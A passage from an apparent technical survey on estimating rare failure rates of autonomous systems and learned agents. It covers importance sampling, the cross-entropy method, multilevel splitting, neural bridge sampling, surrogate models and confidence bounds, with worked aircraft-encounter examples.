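| (2.5, 3.6) | Safe | 0 |
| (3.0, 3.0) | Failure | 0.00025 |
| (−3.1, 3.05) | Failure | 0.00016 |
| (3.2, 3.4) | Failure | 0.000041 |
| (4.5, 4.0) | Failure | 0.00000014 |

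The average weight of a failing run is 0.0000146. Multiplying this weight by the fraction of runs that fail, one quarter, gives the true failure rate of 3.6 in a million.

The number of runs needed comes from the integral in the variance formula. Completing the square in the exponent turns it into a product of tail probabilities:

∫ (p(x)² / q(x)) 1{m(x) ≤ 0} dx ≈ 4 e¹⁸ × (9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁰

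The number in brackets is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 6. Dividing the result by p² = 1.33 × 10⁻¹¹ gives 19.2, and subtracting one gives D = 18.2. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 1,800 runs, while plain Monte Carlo takes 15,000 times as many. At 24 seconds per run, as in the drone simulation described earlier, the test would take 12 hours instead of 21 years.

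Causing more failures doesn't necessarily reduce the number of runs needed. If the two centres move outward to the average failures, (3.28, 3.28) and (−3.28, 3.28), 37% of runs fail instead of 25%. But the test still needs about 1,800 runs, because the weights become more uneven.

A narrower proposal, with a normal distribution matched to the centre and spread of each mode, would give estimates with infinite variance. The failures in each mode are tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of only 0.27 in each coordinate. The proposal's density would therefore fall away so fast that a failure at (5, 5) would have a weight of nearly three million. Almost no test would include such a failure, so the estimates would look stable despite their infinite variance.

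A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, in which testers draw a fixed share of runs, such as 10%, from the disturbance model itself. With a 10% share, the proposal density is at least a tenth of p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this raises the number of runs needed from about 1,800 to about 2,000. Even if the rest of the proposal were useless, the test would need at most about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

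### Learning a proposal step by step

In the example, we could place the centres by hand because we knew the failure region. The cross-entropy method learns where to place them from the runs themselves. Testers choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with movable centres, and look for the member closest to the failure distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smallest when the average of log q(x) over the failure distribution is largest. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the solution is a weighted average of the failures found:

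new centre = Σ w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), summing over the runs that failed

At first there are no failures to average. As in the diffusion sampler, the remedy is to relax the definition of failure and tighten it in stages:

1. Draw disturbances from the current proposal, starting with the disturbance model, and run the system on each.
2. Sort the runs by safety margin and set a threshold so that a fixed share, usually between 1% and 20%, falls below it. If that would put the threshold below zero, set it to zero.
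3. Refit the proposal to the runs below the threshold, using their weights.
4. Repeat until the threshold is zero and the proposal has been refitted to real failures, then use it for a final estimate.

The following rounds show the method on the two-aircraft example with a share of 10%, ignoring random variation. The proposal has two peaks of fixed spread, and the method refits each peak to the runs on its own side.

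| Round | Centres of the peaks | Runs that fail | New threshold for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (disturbance model) | 3.6 in a million | 2.24 |
| 2 | (±1.34, 1.34) | 0.2% | 1.19 |
| 3 | (±2.21, 2.21) | 5% | 0.31 |
| 4 | (±3.00, 3.00) | 25% | 0 |
| Final estimate | (±3.28, 3.28) | 37% | – |

With 1,000 runs per round, the search would take 4,000 runs before the final estimate. The weights in step 3 correct each round for the bias of the proposal that produced it, so the proposal's peaks settle where failures are common in operation rather than at the most extreme disturbances.

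The family of distributions must be able to represent the failures. A single peak of fixed spread would be centered at (0, 3.28), midway between climbs and descents, where only 0.16% of runs fail. Testers therefore have to guess how many peaks to allow, and a peak can still settle on the wrong mode.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that answer maths word problems. The disturbance is the set of names and numbers that fill the blanks in a problem, and the proposal is a separate list of probabilities for each blank. Because an answer is either right or wrong, there is no margin to relax. The method can refit only to actual failures, so it needs some in its early rounds.

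The reduction in runs depended on how concentrated the errors were. In one case, 81% of a model's errors on one problem occurred when one of the numbers was 35, and the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. But across 17 combinations of model and problem, with the largest number of votes per answer and a 10% defensive share, the median reduction was less than fivefold. When errors are spread over many inputs, a proposal gains little by sampling some inputs more often than others.

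### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A yes-or-no outcome is a bigger problem when the tested system almost never fails. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem with two simulated agents, a humanoid that has to stay standing and a racing car that must not hit a wall. The humanoid fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as its whole training, about 300,000 episodes, would yield fewer than three falls on average, far too few to fit a proposal.

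But the agent had failed often while it was still learning. Uesato and colleagues used the training log to teach a network to predict f(x), the probability that a run fails if it starts from condition x. For the humanoid, x is a starting pose, and for the car, it is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions, so it could learn how failures changed as the agent improved. The researchers left out the earliest part of training, when failures were so common that they were little help in predicting when the finished agent would fail.

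The predictions are still useful if they are all too high or too low by the same factor. Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. The network can then learn which conditions are difficult from weak agents, which fail often. If it overestimates the weakness of the finished agent tenfold, every prediction is ten times too high, but the proposal stays the same because rescaling removes the shared factor.

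To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the normal distribution, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the risk predictions to build a proposal distribution. The table gives the number of simulated episodes needed. The figures for the first failure are medians over five agents.

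| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in the median case | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The failure rate rows show how many episodes it took for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. This is a much looser standard than a relative error of 10%. The reduction in episodes is smaller than for finding a first failure because one very dangerous starting pose is enough to produce a fall, while an accurate rate also requires sampling the less dangerous poses that cause some of the falls.

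Computing time also fell by less than the number of episodes did. Finding one humanoid fall took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including training, the procedure was 61 times faster for the humanoid, while the number of episodes fell by a factor of 3,100. For the car, the whole procedure was 27 times faster.

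The method also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from different points in training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the predictor-based estimates, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose on average. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

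### Why the best proposal uses a square root

It seems natural to test each starting condition in proportion to how many failures it causes, which means making q(x) proportional to p(x) f(x). Uesato and colleagues prove that this is wrong when the outcome still depends on chance after the testers have chosen x. The part of the variance that depends on the proposal is now

∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x). Intuitively, testers should do more runs where the outcomes vary more, and a yes-or-no outcome with a small probability f has a standard deviation of about √f.

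Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard and lead to failure in 25% of runs, while the other 99% are easy and lead to failure in one run out of 10,000. The overall failure rate is then 0.26%.

| Proposal proportional to | Share of runs with hard starts | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| p(x), as in plain Monte Carlo | 1% | 38,000 |
| p(x) f(x) | 96% | 38,000 |
| p(x) √f(x) | 34% | 3,200 |

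The natural choice of sampling distribution is no better than plain Monte Carlo. It samples easy starting conditions so rarely that a failure under easy conditions counts 2,500 times as much as a failure under hard ones, and the estimate jumps whenever an easy-condition failure occurs. Using the square root instead reduces this ratio to 50.

If every starting condition either always fails or never fails, f(x) is one or zero and the square root makes no difference. This is the case in the two-aircraft example, where x contains all the randomness. Kim and colleagues give the best proposal without the square root, although their language models can answer the same problem correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Omitting it matters less because Kim and colleagues take a majority vote over several answers, which makes the outcome more predictable.

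Testers can sample from the square-root proposal by drawing a starting condition from the disturbance model and keeping it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, they discard it and draw again, which takes very little compute because only the network has to run, not the simulator. Each failure is then weighted by the average of √f over the disturbance model, divided by √f(x).

If the network wrongly gives a dangerous condition a very low f(x), the test will probably miss it and underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues argue that learning from weak agents makes the opposite error, an f(x) that is too high, more common. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any in the training log. They suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

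### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

A predictor trained on weak agents helps only if the finished agent fails in related ways. As one test of this, Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The humanoid fell after a median of about 10,000 episodes, 11 times sooner than with random testing, but for one of the five humanoids none of the old failures recurred. The car had trained on sharper bends than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the tracks it had failed could occur in the test, and the finished agent passed all of them. An agent can learn to handle the cases it once failed and still find similar ones difficult, and the predictor has to find those similar cases.

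Biagiola and Tonella made the same assumption in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), which studied a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car driving on a road. They also trained a predictor on each agent's training log, but they altered conditions step by step to raise the predicted risk instead of choosing the riskiest of many random conditions. This search found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. But this kind of search doesn't record how likely it was to reach each condition, so its failures can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate.

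In the most direct check, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reran logged training cases from the same three tasks with the finished agents. The last two rows below are calculated from the paper's counts and overall failure rates.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, now pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
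| Passed in training, now fail | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Old failures that fail again | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Old passes that now fail | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

In the humanoid and road-driving tasks, the finished agent was about ten times as likely to fail a case that an earlier version had failed as one that it had passed. In parking, it was about 90 times as likely. This supports the assumption as far as a proposal needs it, since a proposal only has to reflect where failures are more common. But more than half of the finished humanoid's failures were in cases that an earlier version had passed, so a search limited to cases near old failures could miss many of them. Some of the changes in outcome may be due to random exploration in training, which can make an agent fail a case it would normally pass.

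A simple network like the one Uesato and colleagues used for the car predicted these agents' failures only modestly well. When Xu and colleagues averaged ten such networks and ran the 50 conditions with the highest predicted risk, they found an average of 2.7 new failures in parking, compared with 0.5 for random conditions. On the road they found 6.4, which may be no better than chance, since the finished agent failed on about 13% of the logged roads. Their own predictor learns a model of how each run unfolds and uses it to simulate the run before estimating the risk. With the same selection method, it found 6.6 failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 on the road.

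These agents were far less reliable than the ones in the 2018 study. The finished humanoid here fell in 6.6% of the logged cases, about 7,000 times as often as the DeepMind humanoid. The re-runs are therefore good evidence about agents that fail fairly often. Once an agent's common failures have been eliminated, the remaining ones may be less like its early mistakes. The main evidence that the approach still works for such agents is the DeepMind results.

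### Choosing disturbances during the run

So far, testers have chosen the starting condition and left the rest of the run to chance. If they also choose the gusts and sensor errors at every step, the weight of a run is a product of one weight per step:

w = Π p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* uses this product for whole runs, and a single weight when only the starting situation comes from the proposal.

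Products of many weights vary enormously. Suppose the proposal shifts 100 standard normal gusts by 0.3 standard deviations each, and none of them affects the outcome. Each shift multiplies the integral in the variance formula by exp(0.3²), or about 1.09. Over 100 steps these factors multiply to e⁹, so the test needs at least 8,000 times as many runs. A good proposal therefore has to leave most disturbances unchanged and shift only those that matter, so it must depend on the current state, sₜ. The Bellman equation gives the ideal rule for this if the states are few enough to list.

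A trained stress tester is another source of such a rule. Adaptive stress testing produces likely failures but no failure rate, and Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, found a way to get one at NASA's Ames Research Center. They train a tester that, in any state s, outputs the disturbance π(s) that leads to the most likely failure. At each step, the proposal draws an ordinary disturbance and usually adds π(s) to it:

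q(x | s) = 0.05 p(x) + 0.95 p(x − π(s))

This assumes that the disturbances average zero. The two-aircraft example applies the same idea in a single step, using two normal distributions centred on the most likely failures, except that it also includes a 5% share of ordinary disturbances.

The test case was a small aircraft approaching a runway. Gusts push it sideways for ten steps, and it does nothing to correct its course. The landing fails if the aircraft ends up too far to either side. A formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, or 19% too low, with a reported standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 20 trillion runs to achieve that standard deviation.

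Still, 10 million runs is a lot for such a simple problem, and the reported precision is probably overstated. The proposal changes the gusts but draws the aircraft's starting position from its ordinary distribution. The paper's parameters imply that a typical failed landing begins more than five standard deviations off the centreline. Only about six in 10 million ordinary starts are that far out, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of runs. Drawing the starting position from the proposal too should help considerably. Lipkis and Agogino also warn that a poorly trained tester consistently leads to underestimates, and that the method gets worse as runs get longer.

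Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train the proposal directly for estimation. A neural network receives the current state and outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. Training starts from the ordinary disturbances and repeats three steps:

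1. Simulate new runs with the current proposal and record their weights.
2. Update a stored set of runs by Markov chain Monte Carlo, accepting or rejecting each new run according to its weight relative to that of a stored run. Near misses also count a little, as they did with the softened boundary in the Hamiltonian method.
3. Adjust the network so that the disturbances in the stored runs become more likely.

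The stored runs come to resemble draws from the failure distribution, and the network learns to reproduce them. The final estimate uses the recorded runs from all rounds and counts only true failures.

The test used four simulated systems with failure rates between 20 and 66 in a million. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which plain Monte Carlo would produce between one and three failures on average. The table shows the average absolute error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true rate. The cross-entropy method here used the same proposal in every state, and the reinforcement learning method is from Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022).

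| System | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but a proposal that ignores its angle has to push the same way in every state. The cross-entropy method learned to push in one direction, so it found only the falls on that side and underestimated the failure rate by about half. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it is already leaning, so it can produce both kinds of fall with a single normal distribution per state. With the F-16, the state-dependent proposal exaggerated the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull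 up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

The smallest errors in the table are about as small as this comparison can detect. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true rates from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, this yields about 196 failures, which gives the reference rate a relative error of 7%, slightly more than the new method's 6% error.

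## How can very rare failures be reached in stages or with fewer simulator runs?

The cross-entropy method approaches failure by lowering a threshold step by step, but engineers must first choose the shape of its proposal distribution, such as two bell-shaped peaks. Multilevel splitting also lowers a threshold in steps but needs no proposal distribution. It keeps the most dangerous runs, makes altered copies of them, and counts how many get past each threshold. If this still takes too many runs, engineers can fit a fast statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next run.

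### A rare event as a product of likelier ones

Take a series of falling thresholds for the safety margin, L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0. A run with a margin below one threshold is also below all the earlier ones, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(m ≤ L₁) × P(m ≤ L₂ | m ≤ L₁) × … × P(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ L_{K−1})

If each factor is around 0.1, a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it. The difficulty is in getting samples for the later factors, which must come from the disturbance model restricted to disturbances below the previous threshold. The idea is old. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, and the version that sets its own thresholds to Cérou and Guyader in 2007. That version works as follows, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it:

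1. Draw N disturbances from the disturbance model and run the system on each.
2. Sort the runs by safety margin and set a threshold so that a fixed share, say the lowest tenth, falls below it. If that would put the threshold below zero, set it to zero.
3. Record the share of runs below the threshold. If the threshold is zero, stop and multiply all the recorded shares.
4. Otherwise discard the runs above the threshold and replace them with copies of the survivors.
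5. Change each copy by several steps of a Markov chain, rejecting any change that takes the margin back above the threshold. Return to step 2.

The Markov chain also accepts or rejects changes according to their density under the disturbance model, so likely disturbances remain more common than unlikely ones. In the two-aircraft example with a tenth kept, ignoring random variation, the stages are:

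| Stage | Threshold for the margin | Share of the stage's samples below it | Share of all encounters below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.36 | 3.6 in a million |

A standard approximation for the accuracy appears in work on wireless networks by López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*. If pₖ is the factor at stage k, then

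(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖN)

With 1,000 samples per stage, each of the five full stages adds 0.009 to the sum and the last adds about 0.002. The total is 0.047, and its square root gives a relative error of about 22%. The six stages use 6,000 samples. The same number of plain Monte Carlo runs would produce 0.02 failures on average, and reaching a 22% relative error would take about 5.9 million runs.

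Keeping a larger share of the samples makes each factor easier to estimate but adds stages. If the algorithm keeps half, the relative error falls to about 13%, but it needs 18 full stages to nearly reach the failure region.

### What the copies cost

The figure of 6,000 leaves out the Markov chain steps. Each change to a copy needs a new simulator run to check whether the changed disturbance stays below the threshold. With ten steps for each of the 900 copies, the five refills take 45,000 runs, and the whole test takes 46,000. That is still about 130 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo would need.

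The approximation also treats the samples within a stage as independent, but copies of the same survivor aren't. If the chain rejected every change, the 1,000 samples would contain 100 different runs after the first stage, ten after the second and one after the third. Real chains do better, but the loss of precision can still be large. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, tested subset simulation, a form of splitting common in structural engineering, on a formula with 101 random inputs and a failure rate of about 7 in a million. They used 50,000 samples per stage, and their run counts imply that they kept a tenth. The approximation gives a relative error of 3%, but their estimates varied by 15% from one test to the next. The 50,000 samples therefore gave only about as much precision as 2,000 independent ones.

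Like the chains in the Hamiltonian method, copies rarely cross from one failure mode to another after the first few stages. In the two-aircraft example, each cull then shifts the share of climbs slightly by chance. With 1,000 samples, that share would typically be about ten percentage points away from the correct 50% by the last stage. The estimated failure rate is still right on average, but the proportions of the final samples are only a rough guide to how likely each failure mode is.

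Runs that unfold over time can be copied with less computation. López and Azarbahram save the simulator's state when a run first crosses a threshold, then continue several copies from that state with fresh random disturbances. This needs no Markov chain and avoids simulating the early part of the run again. But the simulator must be able to pause and restart from a saved state, which the compiled ACAS X software could not do.

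In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) showed 21 practitioners at a car maker 17 research papers on testing self-driving systems, including one on subset simulation. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques and that the main limit was the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

### Smooth barriers and a learned map

A hard threshold gives the Markov chain no direction. Below it, the chain follows the disturbance model and moves towards failure only by luck, and at the threshold it simply rejects changes. Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the threshold with a penalty that grows with the safety margin:

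ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max(m(x), 0))

At β = 0, this is the disturbance model. As β rises, safe runs become rarer, and in the limit only failures remain. An encounter with a margin of 2 keeps 14% of its original density at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 5. The penalty has a slope wherever the system is safe, so Sinha and colleagues can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that treats a disturbance as a rolling ball. A higher β pulls the ball more towards failure and less towards likely disturbances. The algorithm raises β in steps, choosing each so that the total under the new curve is about 0.3 times the total under the old one.

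Counting samples below a threshold no longer works, because there is no threshold. Instead, the algorithm estimates the ratio between successive totals, Zₖ and Zₖ₋₁, from the samples of both stages:

Zₖ / Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k−1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k)

The failure rate is the product of these ratios and the share of samples in the last stage that fail. This technique, called bridge sampling, is accurate only if the two stages overlap. If few samples from one stage are plausible in the other, a handful of samples dominate both averages.

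Adding more stages would improve the overlap, but each stage requires more simulator runs. Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes a reversible map, to turn the samples of each stage into a standard normal distribution. Two stages that lie far apart in the original space overlap almost completely after mapping. The ratio of the totals stays the same if the formula corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space. The mapping also helps the Markov chain explore, since it moves through a simple, round distribution instead of a thin, curved region.

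On the two-aircraft example, the method used 11 stages of 1,000 samples, with eight Markov chain steps per sample in each stage. Training the map took no simulator runs, but using it to compute the ratios took two more runs per sample in each stage. The total was 111,000 runs.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared error multiplied by the amount of computation grows with the square of log p, where p is the failure rate. Estimating a rate of one in a million therefore takes about four times as much computation as estimating a rate of one in a thousand, while with plain Monte Carlo it takes a thousand times as much. The proof assumes many samples and Markov chains that run until their states no longer depend on where they started, which engineers can't guarantee for a real simulator.

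### Two rockets and two racing drivers

The table shows each method's typical error as a percentage of the true failure rate, calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report for ten trials. Within each row, all methods had the same number of simulator runs per trial, between 71,000 and 111,000.

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Smooth barriers, no map | Neural bridge sampling |
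|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-aircraft example | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Rocket with stronger boosters | 23 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket with weaker boosters | 240 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In the two-aircraft example, plain Monte Carlo would need about 54 million runs to match neural bridge sampling. The importance-sampling proposal from the last section would need only about 3,600, but we could place it by hand only because we knew where the failures were. Splitting also did well here. Sinha and colleagues replaced only the safest tenth of the samples at each stage, and the standard approximation predicts a 12% error for that version, almost exactly what they measured.

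However, ten trials give only a rough estimate of an error. For the rocket with stronger boosters, the formula for plain Monte Carlo predicts an error of 69%, but the trials gave 105%. The difference between 10% and 11% in the same row is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the map may not have helped with that rocket.

Sinha and colleagues tested neural bridge sampling on two simulated rockets that have to land upright within 15 metres of the centre of a pad while 100 random numbers set the gusts of wind. Both rockets have conventional controllers with no neural network. The boosters that correct for wind can supply 15% of the main engine's thrust on one rocket and 10% on the other. More thrust makes landing safer but reduces the payload. The stronger boosters cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, but neither rocket meets the target of one failure in 100,000 landings. Neural bridge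 sampling could show that both rockets miss the target, whereas plain Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations could show this only for the rocket with weaker boosters. Knowing that both fall short, a designer can enlarge the pad or build a better rocket. Gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the failures.

The racing drivers are two learned policies that steer a simulated car using images of the track. Their average rewards are almost the same, 903 for AttentionAgentRacer and 899 for WorldModelRacer, and each varies by nearly 50 from track to track. Sinha and colleagues counted a reward of 150 or less as a failure. AttentionAgentRacer fails about two and a half times as often as WorldModelRacer, although its average reward is slightly higher. Most failures occur on tracks with abrupt changes between one checkpoint and the next. With the failure threshold raised to 225,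 AttentionAgentRacer had two distinct failure modes and WorldModelRacer had one.

Average reward gives no reason to prefer WorldModelRacer, and a single test of about 100,000 runs would not have reliably shown which driver fails less often. With errors of 48% and 35%, the difference between the two estimated failure rates is only a little larger than its own standard deviation. The ranking is convincing because it is based on ten trials per driver, and because two million plain runs of each driver gave the same ranking, with about 50 failures against 19 for WorldModelRacer.

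This was also the hardest test for the method. The simulator draws images, so software can't differentiate it to get slopes. Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the most recent runs and used its slopes. A run could take up to a minute, so they stopped at two million plain runs.

### Letting a model choose the next run

If a single run takes minutes or hours, even 50,000 runs take too long. Engineers can use a surrogate model, which is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome for any untested disturbance, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested ones. If the aircraft pass safely at (2.9, 2.9) and fail at (3.1, 3.1), the surrogate will place the edge of the failure region somewhere in between, and engineers will learn far more from a run at (3.0, 3.0) than from one at (0,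 0).

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, built a method on this idea that needs only a pass or fail from each run. In every round, it chooses three disturbances by three rules:

1. **Explore.** Pick the point where the surrogate is most uncertain, giving preference to likely disturbances. The preference fades over time, so the search eventually covers unlikely ones too.
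2. **Refine the boundary.** Pick a point where the surrogate gives failure a probability near one half, again with a fading preference for likely disturbances.
3. **Sample the failures.** Draw a disturbance from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, in proportion to its density under the disturbance model.

The system runs on all three, and the surrogate learns from the results. At the end, the method takes a grid of 250,000 disturbances and adds up the probabilities of those that the surrogate predicts will cause failure, without running the simulator again.

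On a test problem with two separate failure regions, Moss and colleagues tried the rules alone and together, using 90 runs each time. Refining the boundary alone gave an average error of 94% in the estimated failure rate, since a search that never explores tends to stay with the first region it finds. Exploring alone gave an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from exploration, although it found few failures.

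The main application was a neural network that detects the runway in camera images so that an aircraft can land itself. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A run counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. In 999 runs, the method found 571 failures, where plain Monte Carlo would have found about six. Its estimate of the failure rate was 0.0058 and stabilized after just over 400 runs. Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

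The true failure rate of that detector is unknown, and the estimate could be steady but wrong. If there were a small pocket of failures between the tested points, the surrogate would miss it and the estimate would still settle. Plain Monte Carlo could have checked the result in less than five hours at one second per image, since measuring a rate of 0.0058 to within 10% takes about 17,000 images. The detector is also only one component of a landing system, and missing the runway in one image does not by itself mean a crash.

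### A rate of five in a million from a hundred runs

Many earlier surrogate methods split their simulator runs into two batches, one to train the surrogate and another to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same runs for both. Its surrogate predicts the safety margin for a disturbance x, which gives the probability π(x) that x causes a failure. The proposal is roughly proportional to p(x)π(x), where p(x) is the density under the disturbance model, and it approaches the failure distribution as the surrogate improves. As in a defensive mixture, some runs are drawn from the disturbance model. The share of these runs shrinks, but slowly enough that the search would eventually reach every region.

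They tested it on a solid round shaft that fails if bending and twisting together overstress the metal, or if the shaft twists too far. The shaft has five random inputs, such as its diameter and the load, and fails 4.7 times in a million. The method estimated this rate well with fewer than 100 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million to get within 10%. For a loaded beam with four random inputs and a failure rate of 350 in a million, the method took about 75 runs.

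The final estimate has two parts. The first is the failure rate according to the surrogate, which takes no simulator runs. The second is meant to correct the surrogate's mistakes by comparing its predictions with the real outcomes:

estimate = average of w(x) 1{surrogate predicts failure} + average of w(x) (real outcome − predicted outcome)

Renganathan and Booth calculate the correction from the same runs that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process of the kind they define reproduces its training data exactly, so the correction is always zero. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the surrogate, although they describe it as unbiased. The surrogate was accurate in these tests because the stress in a shaft is a smooth function of a few inputs. Correcting an inaccurate surrogate would require runs that were not used to train it.

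Learned policies are harder to model with a Gaussian process, which assumes that the margin changes smoothly. A small change in a sensor reading can flip a network's decision, so the margin may jump. Renganathan and Booth list such jumps among the limits of their method, along with large numbers of inputs and runs. The time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and the grid of Moss and colleagues would need about 10²⁷ points for ten inputs instead of two. Neither method can handle an aircraft encounter with a hundred gusts and sensor errors unless engineers first reduce it to a few numbers.

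### When plain Monte Carlo is the better choice

For failure rates above about one in a thousand, Sinha and colleagues found plain Monte Carlo more efficient than any of their staged methods. At that rate, 100,000 plain runs give a relative error of 10%, and neural bridge sampling would need a similar number of runs for its stages. Staged methods can also do worse than plain Monte Carlo at much lower failure rates if the failure region is thin and irregular. On a small neural network that drives a car up a hill and fails about 16 times in a million runs, splitting had a larger error than plain Monte Carlo.

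Plain runs are also easier to reuse. Engineers who have stored ten million encounters can look up how often the aircraft came within 500 feet, how often the system reversed an instruction, or anything else they think of later. A staged test concentrates on one safety margin, so a different safety property usually needs a new test. Plain runs can also all run at once, whereas each stage has to wait for the one before. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, splitting could run only about 90 simulations at a time, however many computers were free.

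The most important advantage is that the error of a plain estimate is easy to judge from the number of failures. Agreement between repeated runs of a more elaborate method is weaker evidence, because the runs can all be wrong in the same direction. Helal and Elvira also tested an older importance-sampling method with a learned map on a 51-input version of their problem. Its estimates varied by only 3% from test to test, but on average they were less than a quarter of the true rate.

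Engineers can use plain Monte Carlo to check the early stages of a splitting test. In the two-aircraft example, about 100 of 100,000 plain Monte Carlo encounters will have a margin below 0.99, the third threshold in the table. If splitting gives a very different rate for that threshold, something is wrong with the Markov chain or the thresholds. Agreement at that threshold does not validate the last three stages, where the samples have been through more rounds of copying and losing a failure mode would matter most.

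## How much confidence does an estimated failure rate deserve?

Suppose a team runs 100,000 encounters with the aircraft policy from the running example and sees no failures. The estimated failure rate and the standard error calculated from the data are both zero, although the policy fails 3.6 times per million encounters. The team needs an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given this result.

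### Runs without a failure

If each run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all end safely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 100,000 clean runs, the team can say that the failure rate is below 30 in a million, about eight times the true figure. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* considers a budget of 50 episodes on a real robot, and 50 clean episodes would show only that the failure rate is below 6%.

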